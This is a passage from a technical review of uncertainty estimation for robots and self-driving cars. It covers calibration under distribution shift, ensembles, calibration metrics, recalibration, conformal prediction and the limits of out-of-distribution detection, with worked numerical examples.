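The recent networks started out too cautious. In harder conditions their confidence still rose relative to accuracy, as it did in the older networks, so the two errors partly cancelled. This can look as if the networks registered the change in conditions. Temperature scaling removes the initial caution, and with it EVA's calibration error under the two strongest levels of distortion was 0.018 and 0.034 worse than with no correction. An engineer who tunes such a network on clean data may be removing caution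 that would have offset some of its overconfidence in bad weather.

Artificial distortions may also be a poor guide to real changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks where conditions changed for practical reasons, such as mammograms from a different scanner or tissue slides with different staining. The best results came from ensembles whose members started from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of data. Improving calibration in the new conditions often made it worse in the old ones. When fitting the calibration correction, the researchers also tried adding unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. This helped single models a good deal but often harmed ensembles.

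*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same problem in foundation models for images of the Earth's surface. Under heavy cloud, temperature scaling barely changed one model's calibration error, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. The engineers had fitted the scaling constant on clear images, which contain no information about clouds. Ensembles helped somewhat, and putting a Gaussian process on top of the network roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. But Ovadia and colleagues had tried a Gaussian process as the last layer on CIFAR-10 and found no advantage over the other last-layer methods, so it may be too early to recommend it in general.

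Ensembles of well-prepared networks look like the safest default if the machine has enough computing power to run them. But all these experiments tested classifiers on still images or data records. None used the classifier to control a moving machine, where one bad estimate affects what the camera records next.

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Some researchers now doubt that disagreement among ensemble members measures ignorance, or that the members' average entropy measures noise.

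Part of the dispute is over how to define epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a model that has narrowed the probability of an event to two candidates, 0 and 1. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the candidates, which here is at its maximum of 1 bit because the candidates are as far apart as possible. Others define it by how many candidates remain, which puts it close to its minimum. A model for which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible seems more uncertain, but its disagreement is only 0.28 bits.

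*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) makes this objection to the entropy formula and prefers one based on variance. The aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the members, and the epistemic part is the variance of p between them. For the ensemble split between 0.01 and 0.99, the aleatoric part is about 0.01 and the epistemic part is about 0.24. *An Isotropic Approach* reports that this version avoids the known faults of mutual information. It doesn't seem to avoid them in the earlier example, where the epistemic part is 0.25 for the two-candidate model and 0.083 for the model that leaves every probability open.

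The practical evidence is more damaging to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In experiments by Mucsányi and others, cited by Kirchhof and colleagues, estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. They were about equally good at spotting unfamiliar inputs, which epistemic estimates are meant to do, and at predicting where human labellers would disagree, which aleatoric estimates are meant to do. Some correlation is expected because a strange image may also be ambiguous, but at 0.999 the two estimates are practically the same measurement. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) also found that neither of the two methods it tested could separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

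*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the trouble to arithmetic. If five ensemble members are each completely certain about a choice between two classes, their votes can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so disagreement can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. A smaller nonzero disagreement requires at least one member to be partly unsure, which also raises the average entropy. For example, if four members give one class a probability of 0 and the fifth gives it 0.1, the average entropy is 0.09 bits and disagreement is 0.05. The formula therefore attributes most of the uncertainty to noise, even though only one member differs from the others.

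They show that this coupling affects cases where the average member entropy is below 1/N bits for N members, though their full description of the boundary is a conjecture that they prove only for two classes. For five members the limit is 0.2 bits, which corresponds to about 97% confidence, and safety decisions mostly happen above that confidence. If each member gives a probability of 0.001, the threshold for the invented car, an ensemble would need about 88 members for the limit to fall below their average entropy.

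The coupling also helps explain why disagreement shrinks as networks grow. Larger networks are more confident, which pushes more of their outputs into the range where average entropy must exceed disagreement. In tests with networks of 4 million to 41 million parameters, disagreement fell to about 20% of total uncertainty for the largest. Adding members to the ensemble raised that share again. Larger networks were still better at detecting unfamiliar images, so a smaller share does not make the estimate useless.

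Other researchers are trying to rebuild the distinction. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives both quantities from the loss function the designer chose, so that they at least follow from a stated goal. The total is the safer number to use for a machine that has to act now. The split is more helpful to engineers deciding what data to collect, provided they check it against cases where they already know the cause of the uncertainty.

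### When every member is wrong together

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble can reveal only the mistakes they don't share. Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = x², and every member is a straight line fitted to values of x between 0 and 1. With plenty of data, all the lines converge on y = x − 1/6, the best straight-line fit, and their disagreement falls to zero. The remaining errors within that range have a standard deviation of about 0.07, which becomes the ensemble's noise estimate. At x = 2, the ensemble predicts 1.83 when the true value is 4, an error 29 times as large as that estimate. More data from the same range would bring the lines closer together but would not correct this error.

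Kirchhof and colleagues use a similar case, a straight line fitted to a curve, to show another split among researchers. Some call the leftover error aleatoric, because no amount of data will remove it as long as the model is a straight line. Others call it epistemic, because a curved model would remove it. An engineer who labels the error aleatoric has no reason to look for a better model.

The Uber car in Tempe had a fault of this type, because its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Ten copies of that software, each fitted to a different sample of drives, would all have lacked that goal, so their agreement would have been no evidence that the pedestrian would stay put. Ensemble members with different designs would help if at least one of them could represent what happens. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* separates a further term, which ties the model's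 estimates to the outside world. The aleatoric and epistemic terms can be computed from the model alone, but this one generally requires knowing the truth.

### Accurate doubt without the ability

An uncertainty estimate without this fault can still be uninformative. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated. Imagine a traffic-light detector at a junction where the light is red 60% of the time. It outputs "60% red" for every image, and over a year the light is red in exactly 60% of them, so its estimates are calibrated. But a car that relied on it would never cross the junction, because a 60% chance of a red light is always too high.

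Even a much better detector than that one can leave the same question open. Say a delivery route has 20 junctions, and the detector correctly reports a 1% chance of error at each. If the errors tend to happen on the same trips, perhaps because low sun causes all of them, as many as 99% of trips could be free of error. If no two errors fall on the same trip, only 80% are. An operator who requires 95% of trips to be free of error would accept the robot in the first case and reject it in the second, although the detector reports the same, correct uncertainty at each junction in both.

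## How to tell whether stated confidence can be trusted

In the delivery example, we assumed that the detector's 1% error figure was correct. In practice, engineers have to check such figures against recorded outcomes, and the usual scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same software.

Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 70. Before each task, a program called an assessor outputs its confidence that the robot will succeed. Assessor A outputs 0.70 every time. Assessor B outputs 0.99 before each of the 70 successes and 0.90 before each of the 30 failures. If the robot acts only when confidence is above 0.8, it would attempt none of the tasks with A and all 100 with B, including the 30 it fails.

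### Four scores for the same record

To measure calibration error, an engineer sorts the n cases into bins by confidence and calculates

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / n) × |success rate in bin k − mean confidence in bin k|,

where nₖ is the number of cases in bin k. A has a single bin, in which both figures are 0.70, so its error is 0. With a separate bin for each of its two outputs, B's error is 0.7 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.90| = 0.277. Like the traffic-light detector that always output 60%, A gets a perfect result, because calibration error ignores whether confidence differs between successes and failures.

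The choice of bins also affects the measured calibration error. Suppose A had output 0.701 before successes and 0.699 before failures. With a bin for each value, its calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.419, even though the outputs moved by only 0.001 and now separate successes from failures perfectly. With one bin from 0.65 to 0.75, the error would be 0.0004. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a similar example and warn that a small binned error does not imply a small true error.

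Small samples have the opposite effect and make calibration look worse than it is. If a perfectly calibrated assessor gives each of ten tasks a 0.7 chance of success, the gap between its confidence and its success rate will average 0.11, because ten tasks usually don't produce exactly seven successes. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that bins holding equal numbers of cases give more accurate estimates than bins of equal width.

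The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower Brier scores are better, so A, which treats every task alike, does better with 0.21 than B does with 0.243. This is because the Brier score is the sum of two faults. The first is the squared gap between confidence and observed frequency, which is 0 for A and 0.243 for B. The second is the uncertainty left among tasks with the same confidence, which is 0.21 for A and 0 for B.

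The Brier score also does not measure how much harm an error causes. The invented car stops when its reported probability of an obstacle is above 0.001. If an obstacle is there, a reported probability of 0.0001 has a squared error of 0.9998, and one of 0.002 has a squared error of 0.996. The scores are nearly equal, but the car hits the obstacle in the first case and stops in the second.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn success has higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting as half:

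AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures).

The 70 successes and 30 failures make 2,100 pairs. B orders all of them correctly and scores 1, while A ties on all of them and scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so B would still score 1 if it output 0.02 before successes and 0.01 before failures. AUROC also doesn't measure how often the robot fails, so a robot that succeeds at 5 tasks in 100 can have the same AUROC as one that succeeds at 95.

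The error-versus-rejection curve shows what the robot gains by declining the tasks with the lowest confidence. For each threshold t, the engineer plots

error(t) = failures with confidence of at least t / tasks with confidence of at least t

against the share of tasks below t. With B, the error is 30% when the robot rejects nothing and 0 when it rejects 30% of tasks. A's curve is a single point at 30%, because the robot must accept or reject all the tasks together. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found published code that treated tied cases as separate decisions. With that code, A's curve would depend on the arbitrary order of the tasks, and could by luck look as good as B's. Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it can't show whether 0.8 is a threshold at which the stated figures mean what they should.

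Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this gives too much weight to confident failures. Among 100 tasks, a failure with the highest confidence adds 0.052 to the area and one ranked 50th adds 0.007, although the robot accepts the first at only about twice as many thresholds. They propose dividing failures by all tasks instead of by accepted tasks, which changes the two contributions to 0.010 and 0.005. The new measure substantially changed the rankings of 13 confidence scores on five of the six datasets they tested.

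### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration passes the stated confidence through a fixed function and leaves the assessor itself alone. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve, the same method that turned the support vector machine's distances into probabilities:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(a × s + b)),

where s is the original score, and the engineer fits a and b to held-out cases. Isotonic regression assumes only that higher confidence should never mean a lower chance of success. It finds the non-decreasing function m that minimises Σ (yᵢ − m(cᵢ))². The algorithm starts from the success rate at each confidence level and merges neighbours that are in the wrong order. If ten tasks each at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 produced 4, 3 and 9 successes, it would map both 0.6 and 0.7 to 7/20 = 0.35, and 0.8 to 0.9.

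Either method corrects B's stated confidence. Isotonic regression maps 0.90 to 0 and 0.99 to 1, and Platt scaling gets closer to those values as its curve steepens. Neither method can help A, which always states the same confidence, because each would only replace that constant with another.

| | A, before and after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.243 | 0 |
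| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Tasks attempted at a threshold of 0.8 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Failures among them | 0 | 30 | 0 |

*CaliPPer* (2026) points out that Platt scaling cannot change AUROC because it keeps every case in the same order. Isotonic regression can create ties but cannot reverse an order. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) proves that if the original ranking is the best possible one, isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities. An engineer who can improve only one thing should therefore usually improve the ranking, which requires information that the confidence score lacks. *CaliPPer*, for example, adjusts each probability according to how far the new case lies from known data, so two cases with the same confidence score can end up ranked differently.

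B's repaired outputs of 0 and 1 are also overconfident. Seventy successes without a failure are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 4.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. Isotonic regression is especially prone to this problem because it can overfit small samples, according to *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018), whereas Platt scaling fits only two numbers. Reusing the training data makes the problem worse. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) notes that a boosted classifier may separate its training examples perfectly, in which case isotonic regression on those examples returns only 0 and 1.

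### Sets that contain the right answer

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe a version called split conformal prediction. For example, a robot that estimates distances could use this method with 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10% to produce ranges that aim to contain the true distance 90% of the time.

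1. Train the model, then collect 99 cases that played no part in training and whose true distances are known.
2. Give each case a score that grows with the model's error, such as the absolute error in metres.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Say it is 0.6 metres.
4. For a new case, return every distance within 0.6 metres of the estimate. If the model estimates 4.0 metres, the set runs from 3.4 to 4.6.

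The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a probability of at least 90%. The new case's score and the 99 calibration scores make 100 in total. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest 90% of the time. This holds for any model, but a bad model produces sets too wide to be useful.

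The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the 100 cases would not change the probability of the data. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but not when 99 summer drives are followed by one in snow.

For a question with two possible answers, the score can be one minus the probability the model gave the true answer. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) interprets a set with one label as a confident prediction and a set with both as ambiguity. An empty set means neither label met the condition. Suppose 30 of the 99 calibration tasks were failures. A's 90th smallest score is 0.70, so every new task gets both labels, "succeed" and "fail". B's is 0.90, so a task B rates at 0.99 gets only "succeed", and a task it rates at 0.90 gets both. A robot that attempts the tasks labelled only "succeed" and refers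 the others to a person would be right every time, even though B's raw figures are badly wrong.

### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and the one an engineer has may do worse than average. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with 99 calibration cases and no tied scores, the true coverage (the share of future prediction sets that contain the right answer) follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About 6 calibration sets in 100 would give coverage below 85%. Using more calibration cases reduces this variation.

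The guarantee is also an average over conditions, which causes more trouble. For example, a fleet might make 90% of its drives by day and 10% by night. If the sets contain the right answer on 95% of day drives and 45% of night drives, the overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. A 90% guarantee therefore holds exactly, even though the sets miss the right answer on 55% of night drives.

Calibrating day and night separately fixes this case if there are enough night drives. About ten of the 99 calibration drives would be at night, and the threshold would be the largest of their ten errors. With only eight night drives, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight errors, which doesn't exist, so the only valid set would be one that includes every answer.

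Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when inputs are continuous, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input without assumptions about the data. A method that met this guarantee would do no better than returning every possible answer 90% of the time and no answer the rest. Coverage therefore has to be guaranteed for chosen groups, and a group that nobody thought of has no guarantee.

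Robots also tend to act on some prediction sets and not on others, so their actions can be wrong more often than the stated error rate. Suppose half of the sets contain both possible labels and are therefore always right, while the other half contain one label and are wrong 20% of the time. The overall error rate is the stated 10%, but a robot that acts only on the single-label sets is wrong twice as often.

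### When conditions drift

Recent methods extend the guarantee to changed conditions, but each needs some knowledge of the change. The simplest kind of knowledge is a limit on the size of the change. One measure of size is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If the new conditions are within a distance ρ of the old, coverage is at least 1 − α − ρ, where α is the chosen error rate. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for its own application. If night drives rise from 10% to 30% in winter and nothing else changes, the distance is at most 0.2 and the guarantee falls from 90% to 70%, though actual coverage would be 80%. If every drive were at night, the guarantee would fall to zero.

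*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) assumes that every case may change by up to a small amount and that a small share of cases may change in any way. The small changes only make the prediction sets wider, while the arbitrary ones reduce coverage unless the engineer raises the threshold. If errors may all grow by 0.2 metres and 5% of cases may change arbitrarily, the robot needs a threshold of roughly the 95th smallest calibration error plus 0.2 metres. If 10% may change arbitrarily, they could use up the whole error allowance, and no finite threshold is safe. The mathematics is sound, but the engineer must find another way to estimate how large future changes will be, such as those next winter.

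If the engineer knows how much the frequency of each condition has changed, weighting the calibration cases can help. In the winter fleet, each night case would count three times and each day case 0.78 times. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) credits Tibshirani and colleagues with proving that this restores coverage when the ratios are known. In practice the engineer has to estimate the ratios, and a condition missing from the calibration set has no cases to weight. The relation between input and answer must also stay the same, so weighting does not correct for a sensor that has slipped out of alignment.

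Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, allow that relation to change too. They combine weighting with a training method that brings the old and new scores closer together. On six datasets, this reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to as little as 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on the classifier's own guesses instead of true labels from the new conditions. Their method still needs a bound on the shift and produces larger sets.

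Labelled examples from the new conditions reduce the number of assumptions needed. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) trained a tumour classifier on images from one hospital and tested it on a mixture in which 10% of the images came from another. The sets produced by standard conformal prediction contained the correct label for 90% of images overall, but for well under 90% of those where the classifier was unreliable, much like the fleet at night. The researchers used some of their 200 to 2,000 labelled images from the mixture to train a failure predictor, and adjusted the sets using its output. This improved coverage of the difficult images without making the sets much larger on average. They acknowledge that the failure predictor may be poor when labels are very scarce.

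A machine that soon learns whether it was right can recalibrate as it goes. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a rule of this kind, called adaptive conformal inference. After each step t, it changes the threshold q to

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With η at 0.1 metres and α at 0.1, each miss widens the margin by 9 centimetres and each hit narrows it by 1. No assumption about the data is needed beyond a maximum possible error. If that maximum is 2 metres, the number of misses can differ from 10% of the steps by at most 21. After 1,000 steps the miss rate must lie between 7.9% and 12.1%, but after 100 it could be anything from 0 to 31%.

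A method could satisfy this kind of guarantee by returning the set of all possible answers nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. Adaptive conformal inference is more sensible, but its threshold keeps moving even when conditions are stable, so its coverage at any one moment fluctuates. Gui and colleagues prove that this problem is partly unavoidable. An algorithm can keep the long-run miss rate within roughly 1/√T of the target after T steps, on any data, and still be about as accurate as split conformal prediction in stable conditions. A tighter bound makes it less accurate in those conditions. Adaptive conformal inference also needs the true answer after every step. A car can get this for its distance to a truck by measuring it on approach, but if it classifies a roadside object as harmless and drives on, it may never get the true answer.

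In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) applied the rule to a simulated car. Their software predicts how safe the next action is and hands control to a more cautious policy when the prediction, minus an adaptive margin, is too low. Over runs of 1,000 steps, the average number of unsafe steps was 287 without the filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with the adaptive margin at a 10% error rate. The number of goals the car reached per run also fell, from 5.9 without the filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive margin. The counts of unsafe steps come from the same learned estimate of safety that the filter uses, so a hazard missing from that estimate would go uncounted. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai call the guarantee "soft" because it limits the long-run share of wrong predictions but would allow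 many in a row.

### From one frame to a whole episode

A car that takes a 0.001 risk of collision at each of 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one collision, and errors in single camera frames accumulate in the same way. If each of n steps has an independent error probability ε, the chance of an episode without error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A drone that makes ten decisions a second makes 6,000 in a ten-minute flight. For 95% of such flights to be free of error, it can make no more than about one error in 117,000 decisions.

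On the delivery route, errors with a common cause spoiled fewer trips, but a common cause can also make danger more frequent. If a car misses a pedestrian in one frame in ten and is in danger only when it misses five frames in a row, the danger arises once in 100,000 cases when the misses are independent, but once in ten when low sun spoils all five frames together.

A robot's own actions also change what it sees next. Suppose a robot arm errs on 1% of steps while on its usual path, but its first error knocks it off that path, and it then errs on 20% of steps. Over 100 steps it will make about eight errors on average. An engineer who measured the error rate on recordings of the usual path would expect one. Frames from those recordings are not exchangeable with the frames the robot sees after a mistake, so conformal prediction calibrated on them would lose its guarantee after the first error,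 when errors become more frequent.

A more direct approach is to treat each episode as one case. The engineer scores each episode by its largest error at any step, collects 99 episodes and uses the 90th smallest score as the threshold. If the next episode is exchangeable with those 99, then with 90% probability none of its errors will exceed the threshold, however they depend on one another. This requires far more data, because a drive of 6,000 frames now counts as one case. A finite threshold at an error rate α requires at least 1/α − 1 episodes, so a limit of one bad episode in 1,000 requires at least 999. The robot must also run the same policy throughout. After a software update that changes how it moves, the old episodes may no longer be exchangeable with the new ones, and the engineer may have to collect a new set.

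## Whether present conditions are familiar

Conformal prediction and recalibration both depend on new cases resembling old ones, and a deployed system has to estimate that resemblance for itself. Out-of-distribution detection attempts to do this by identifying inputs unlike the system's training data. A detector gives each input a novelty score and flags it when the score passes a threshold.

Conditions can differ from the training data in several ways, and Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers have no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution". A delivery drone that trained on daytime images and now flies at night receives new images of the same objects. A pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians receives the same kinds of image in new proportions. A drone with worn motors may see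 nothing new, although the same command now produces a different motion. A monitor that scores one image at a time can detect only the first of these changes.

### Three ways to score novelty

Before a neural network assigns scores to classes, it turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A distance-based detector measures how far a new image's features are from those of the training images, for example from the nearest one or from the centre of each class. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much a class normally varies in each direction. If its features vary by about 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a difference of 1 is half the normal variation in the first direction and ten times the normal variation in the second.

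The weakness of this method is that the network learned its features to separate the classes it knew. A network that tells cars from lorries mainly by size might give a car-sized hay bale the features of a car. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that these detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features, not whether it comes from a new distribution, and that some of the resulting errors are irreducible. Only a few feature dimensions help reveal a new kind of input, and a network usually can't identify those dimensions without examples of that kind.

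Other detectors model the images themselves. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes reconstruction-based methods, which redraw the input and use the difference between the copy and the original as the novelty score. A network trained on roads is expected to redraw anything else badly, but if it has learned to redraw smooth grey surfaces, it may also accurately redraw a grey refrigerator lying in the lane.

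Likelihood-based detectors estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution and flag the improbable ones, but they can miss images unlike any in the training data. Suppose an image consists of 1,000 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image with the highest probability density is a uniform grey, in which every number is 0. Its density is about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical image, so the detector would rate a blank grey frame from a broken camera as the most normal image possible, even though nothing like it would appear in the training data.

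Researchers dispute whether this explains failures on realistic inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites Zhang and others, who consider the explanation implausible. They argue that tiny errors in the estimated density are enough to make a detector fail, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

Output-based scores use only the classifier's final scores, so engineers can add them to a finished network. The simplest is the highest class probability. Raw scores of 4 and 0 give a top probability of 98%, and so do raw scores of 14 and 10, because the conversion to probabilities discards their overall size. The energy score keeps it. For raw scores f₁, f₂ and so on, in its simplest form it is

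energy = log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …),

which is 4.02 in one case and 14.02 in the other. A newer score, LogitGap, subtracts the average of the other raw scores from the highest. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposed it after finding that familiar images tend to have a higher top score, while unfamiliar ones have higher scores among the remaining classes.

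The classifier's mistakes affect all these scores. A confident answer to an unfamiliar input, such as the 70 km/h sign that resembled a known class, raises no alarm, but a blurred image of an ordinary street may raise one because the classifier is unsure. Fang and colleagues report that detectors do much better when engineers can train them on examples of unfamiliar inputs. They call this a strong assumption, since the engineers need those examples before the machine encounters such inputs in use.

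### Familiarity and correctness

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some errors and flag some situations that the system handles correctly. A team could check this for driving software by sorting 1,000 scenes by whether the training data contained similar ones and whether the software handled them correctly.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 930 scenes. A car brakes ahead on a dry street in daylight, and the software slows down. | 20 scenes. A pedestrian stands at the kerb. The software predicts that she will wait, but she steps out. |
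| Unfamiliar | 40 scenes. Someone has covered a parked car in artificial grass. The software treats it as an obstacle and steers around it. | 10 scenes. A lorry lies on its side across the road, and the software classes its white roof as open road. |

A perfect novelty detector would raise 50 alarms, 40 of them in scenes that the software handled correctly, and would give no warning of 20 of the 30 errors. The software can fail in a familiar scene, as it did at the kerb, and succeed in an unfamiliar one, as it did with the grass-covered car. The alarm is still informative, because the software was wrong in 20% of unfamiliar scenes and only 2% of familiar ones. But the detector's AUROC is 1 for separating familiar from unfamiliar scenes and only 0.65 for separating correct decisions from errors.

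Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, warn that very good scores on novelty benchmarks can give a false impression of safety. They propose judging a monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same test and points out that classifiers often get some of their training examples wrong, even though those inputs are familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies aircraft landing by camera, likewise calls novelty detection at best a rough proxy for errors.

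Another study of camera-based landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), proposes a more specific check of whether the network has found the features that its position estimate relies on. If those features are missing, the monitor should discard the estimate, even if the image looks valid and the estimate is confident. This is closer to testing whether the estimate has any support, though a network can find the right features and still miscalculate.

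### Why no detector works everywhere

In a 2024 paper that extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang and colleagues proved a limit on what any score can achieve.

1. The training data contain only familiar inputs.
2. In use, some unknown share of inputs comes from an unfamiliar source, which could be anything.
3. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as we like to the best available rule as its training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources and every share.
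4. In some pairs the sources overlap, so the same input could come from either.
5. For those inputs, the best rule depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs.
6. The training data are the same whatever that share is, so the algorithm cannot adapt its rule to it.

No algorithm, therefore, meets the standard in premise 3. Suppose a particular dark shape makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones, and every other input is easy to tell apart. If 10% of inputs in use are unfamiliar, accepting the shape as familiar gives an error rate of 1% and rejecting it gives 9%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the two rates swap. More training data would give a better estimate of how often the shape occurs among familiar inputs, but would not help decide whether to accept it.

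Denying premise 4, by assuming that the sources never overlap, is not enough to make detection possible in general. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors of limited flexibility, a group that includes ordinary neural networks, when the number of possible inputs is infinite. (Flexibility here means VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can divide in every possible way.) Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the result to detectors of any flexibility and disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. They also showed that detection remains impossible in general when premise 3 is relaxed so that the algorithm may use as many examples as a particular case requires, with no limit fixed in advance. A finite set of examples always has gaps between its points, and nothing in the examples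 shows whether an unfamiliar source occupies those gaps.

Further assumptions can make detection possible again. Garov and Chaudhuri kept the assumption of no overlap and worked out the consequences of adding several others.

| Extra assumption | Learnable with enough examples? | Can engineers fix the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are at least some known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit within a region of known size |
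| The probability density of the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs is smooth | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| The familiar inputs form a convex region, with no dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The region is convex and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

Fang and colleagues identify other conditions under which detection is learnable. A large enough network can learn it if the sources don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images are finite in number, but the count of possible 50-by-50-pixel images with 256 shades has more than 6,000 digits, so this result helps little in practice. If there are only finitely many candidates for the familiar distribution and the inputs have bounded values, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can be nearly the best on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar source that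 might accompany them. Detection is also learnable if the densities stay within known limits and the available rules form a family of limited flexibility and include one that makes no errors.

The theorems rule out a single novelty detection algorithm that succeeds in every possible situation, but a given detector may still do well on a given road. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues find support for this when the two kinds of input differ clearly in content and style, as photographs and handwritten digits do. When they are similar, detection may be impossible, and the theory is still unsettled.

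In traffic, detectors of unfamiliar conditions seem least reliable where they matter most. A person pushing a bicycle shares features with both pedestrians and cyclists, so a detector may not flag her as unfamiliar.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that nobody has a representative sample of everything outside a model's scope, so an argument that a vehicle is safe cannot soundly state what share of it an advanced detector will catch. Engineers can still measure how often a detector raises false alarms on familiar data and compare detectors on chosen test sets.

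### Changes that affect the task

Many roboticists would say that catching everything unfamiliar is the wrong goal. Sinha and colleagues argue that it matters more whether the whole robot can still do its job. A drone is less likely to crash if its camera software misses an unfamiliar species of bird far away than if it misses a nearby tree. They also observe that training sets shuffle images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a car on one trip may drive through rain the whole way. Their position paper sets out a research programme but reports no experiments, so it leaves open how well the approach works.

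Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, built a detector on a similar idea. They count conditions as out of distribution only if the robot's average cost is higher there than in training. They first train a policy in a way that yields an upper limit on its average cost in training conditions. A robot arm that learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with a cost of 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, had a limit of 0.10, which holds with 99% confidence. They then run the policy n times in the new conditions. If its average cost exceeds the limit by τ, the probability of a result at least that bad in conditions no harder than training is at most

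exp(−2nτ²).

Five failures in ten grasps give a τ of 0.4 and a probability of at most 0.04, which is good evidence that conditions are worse. Four failures give a probability of at most 0.17, which is not good evidence of a change.

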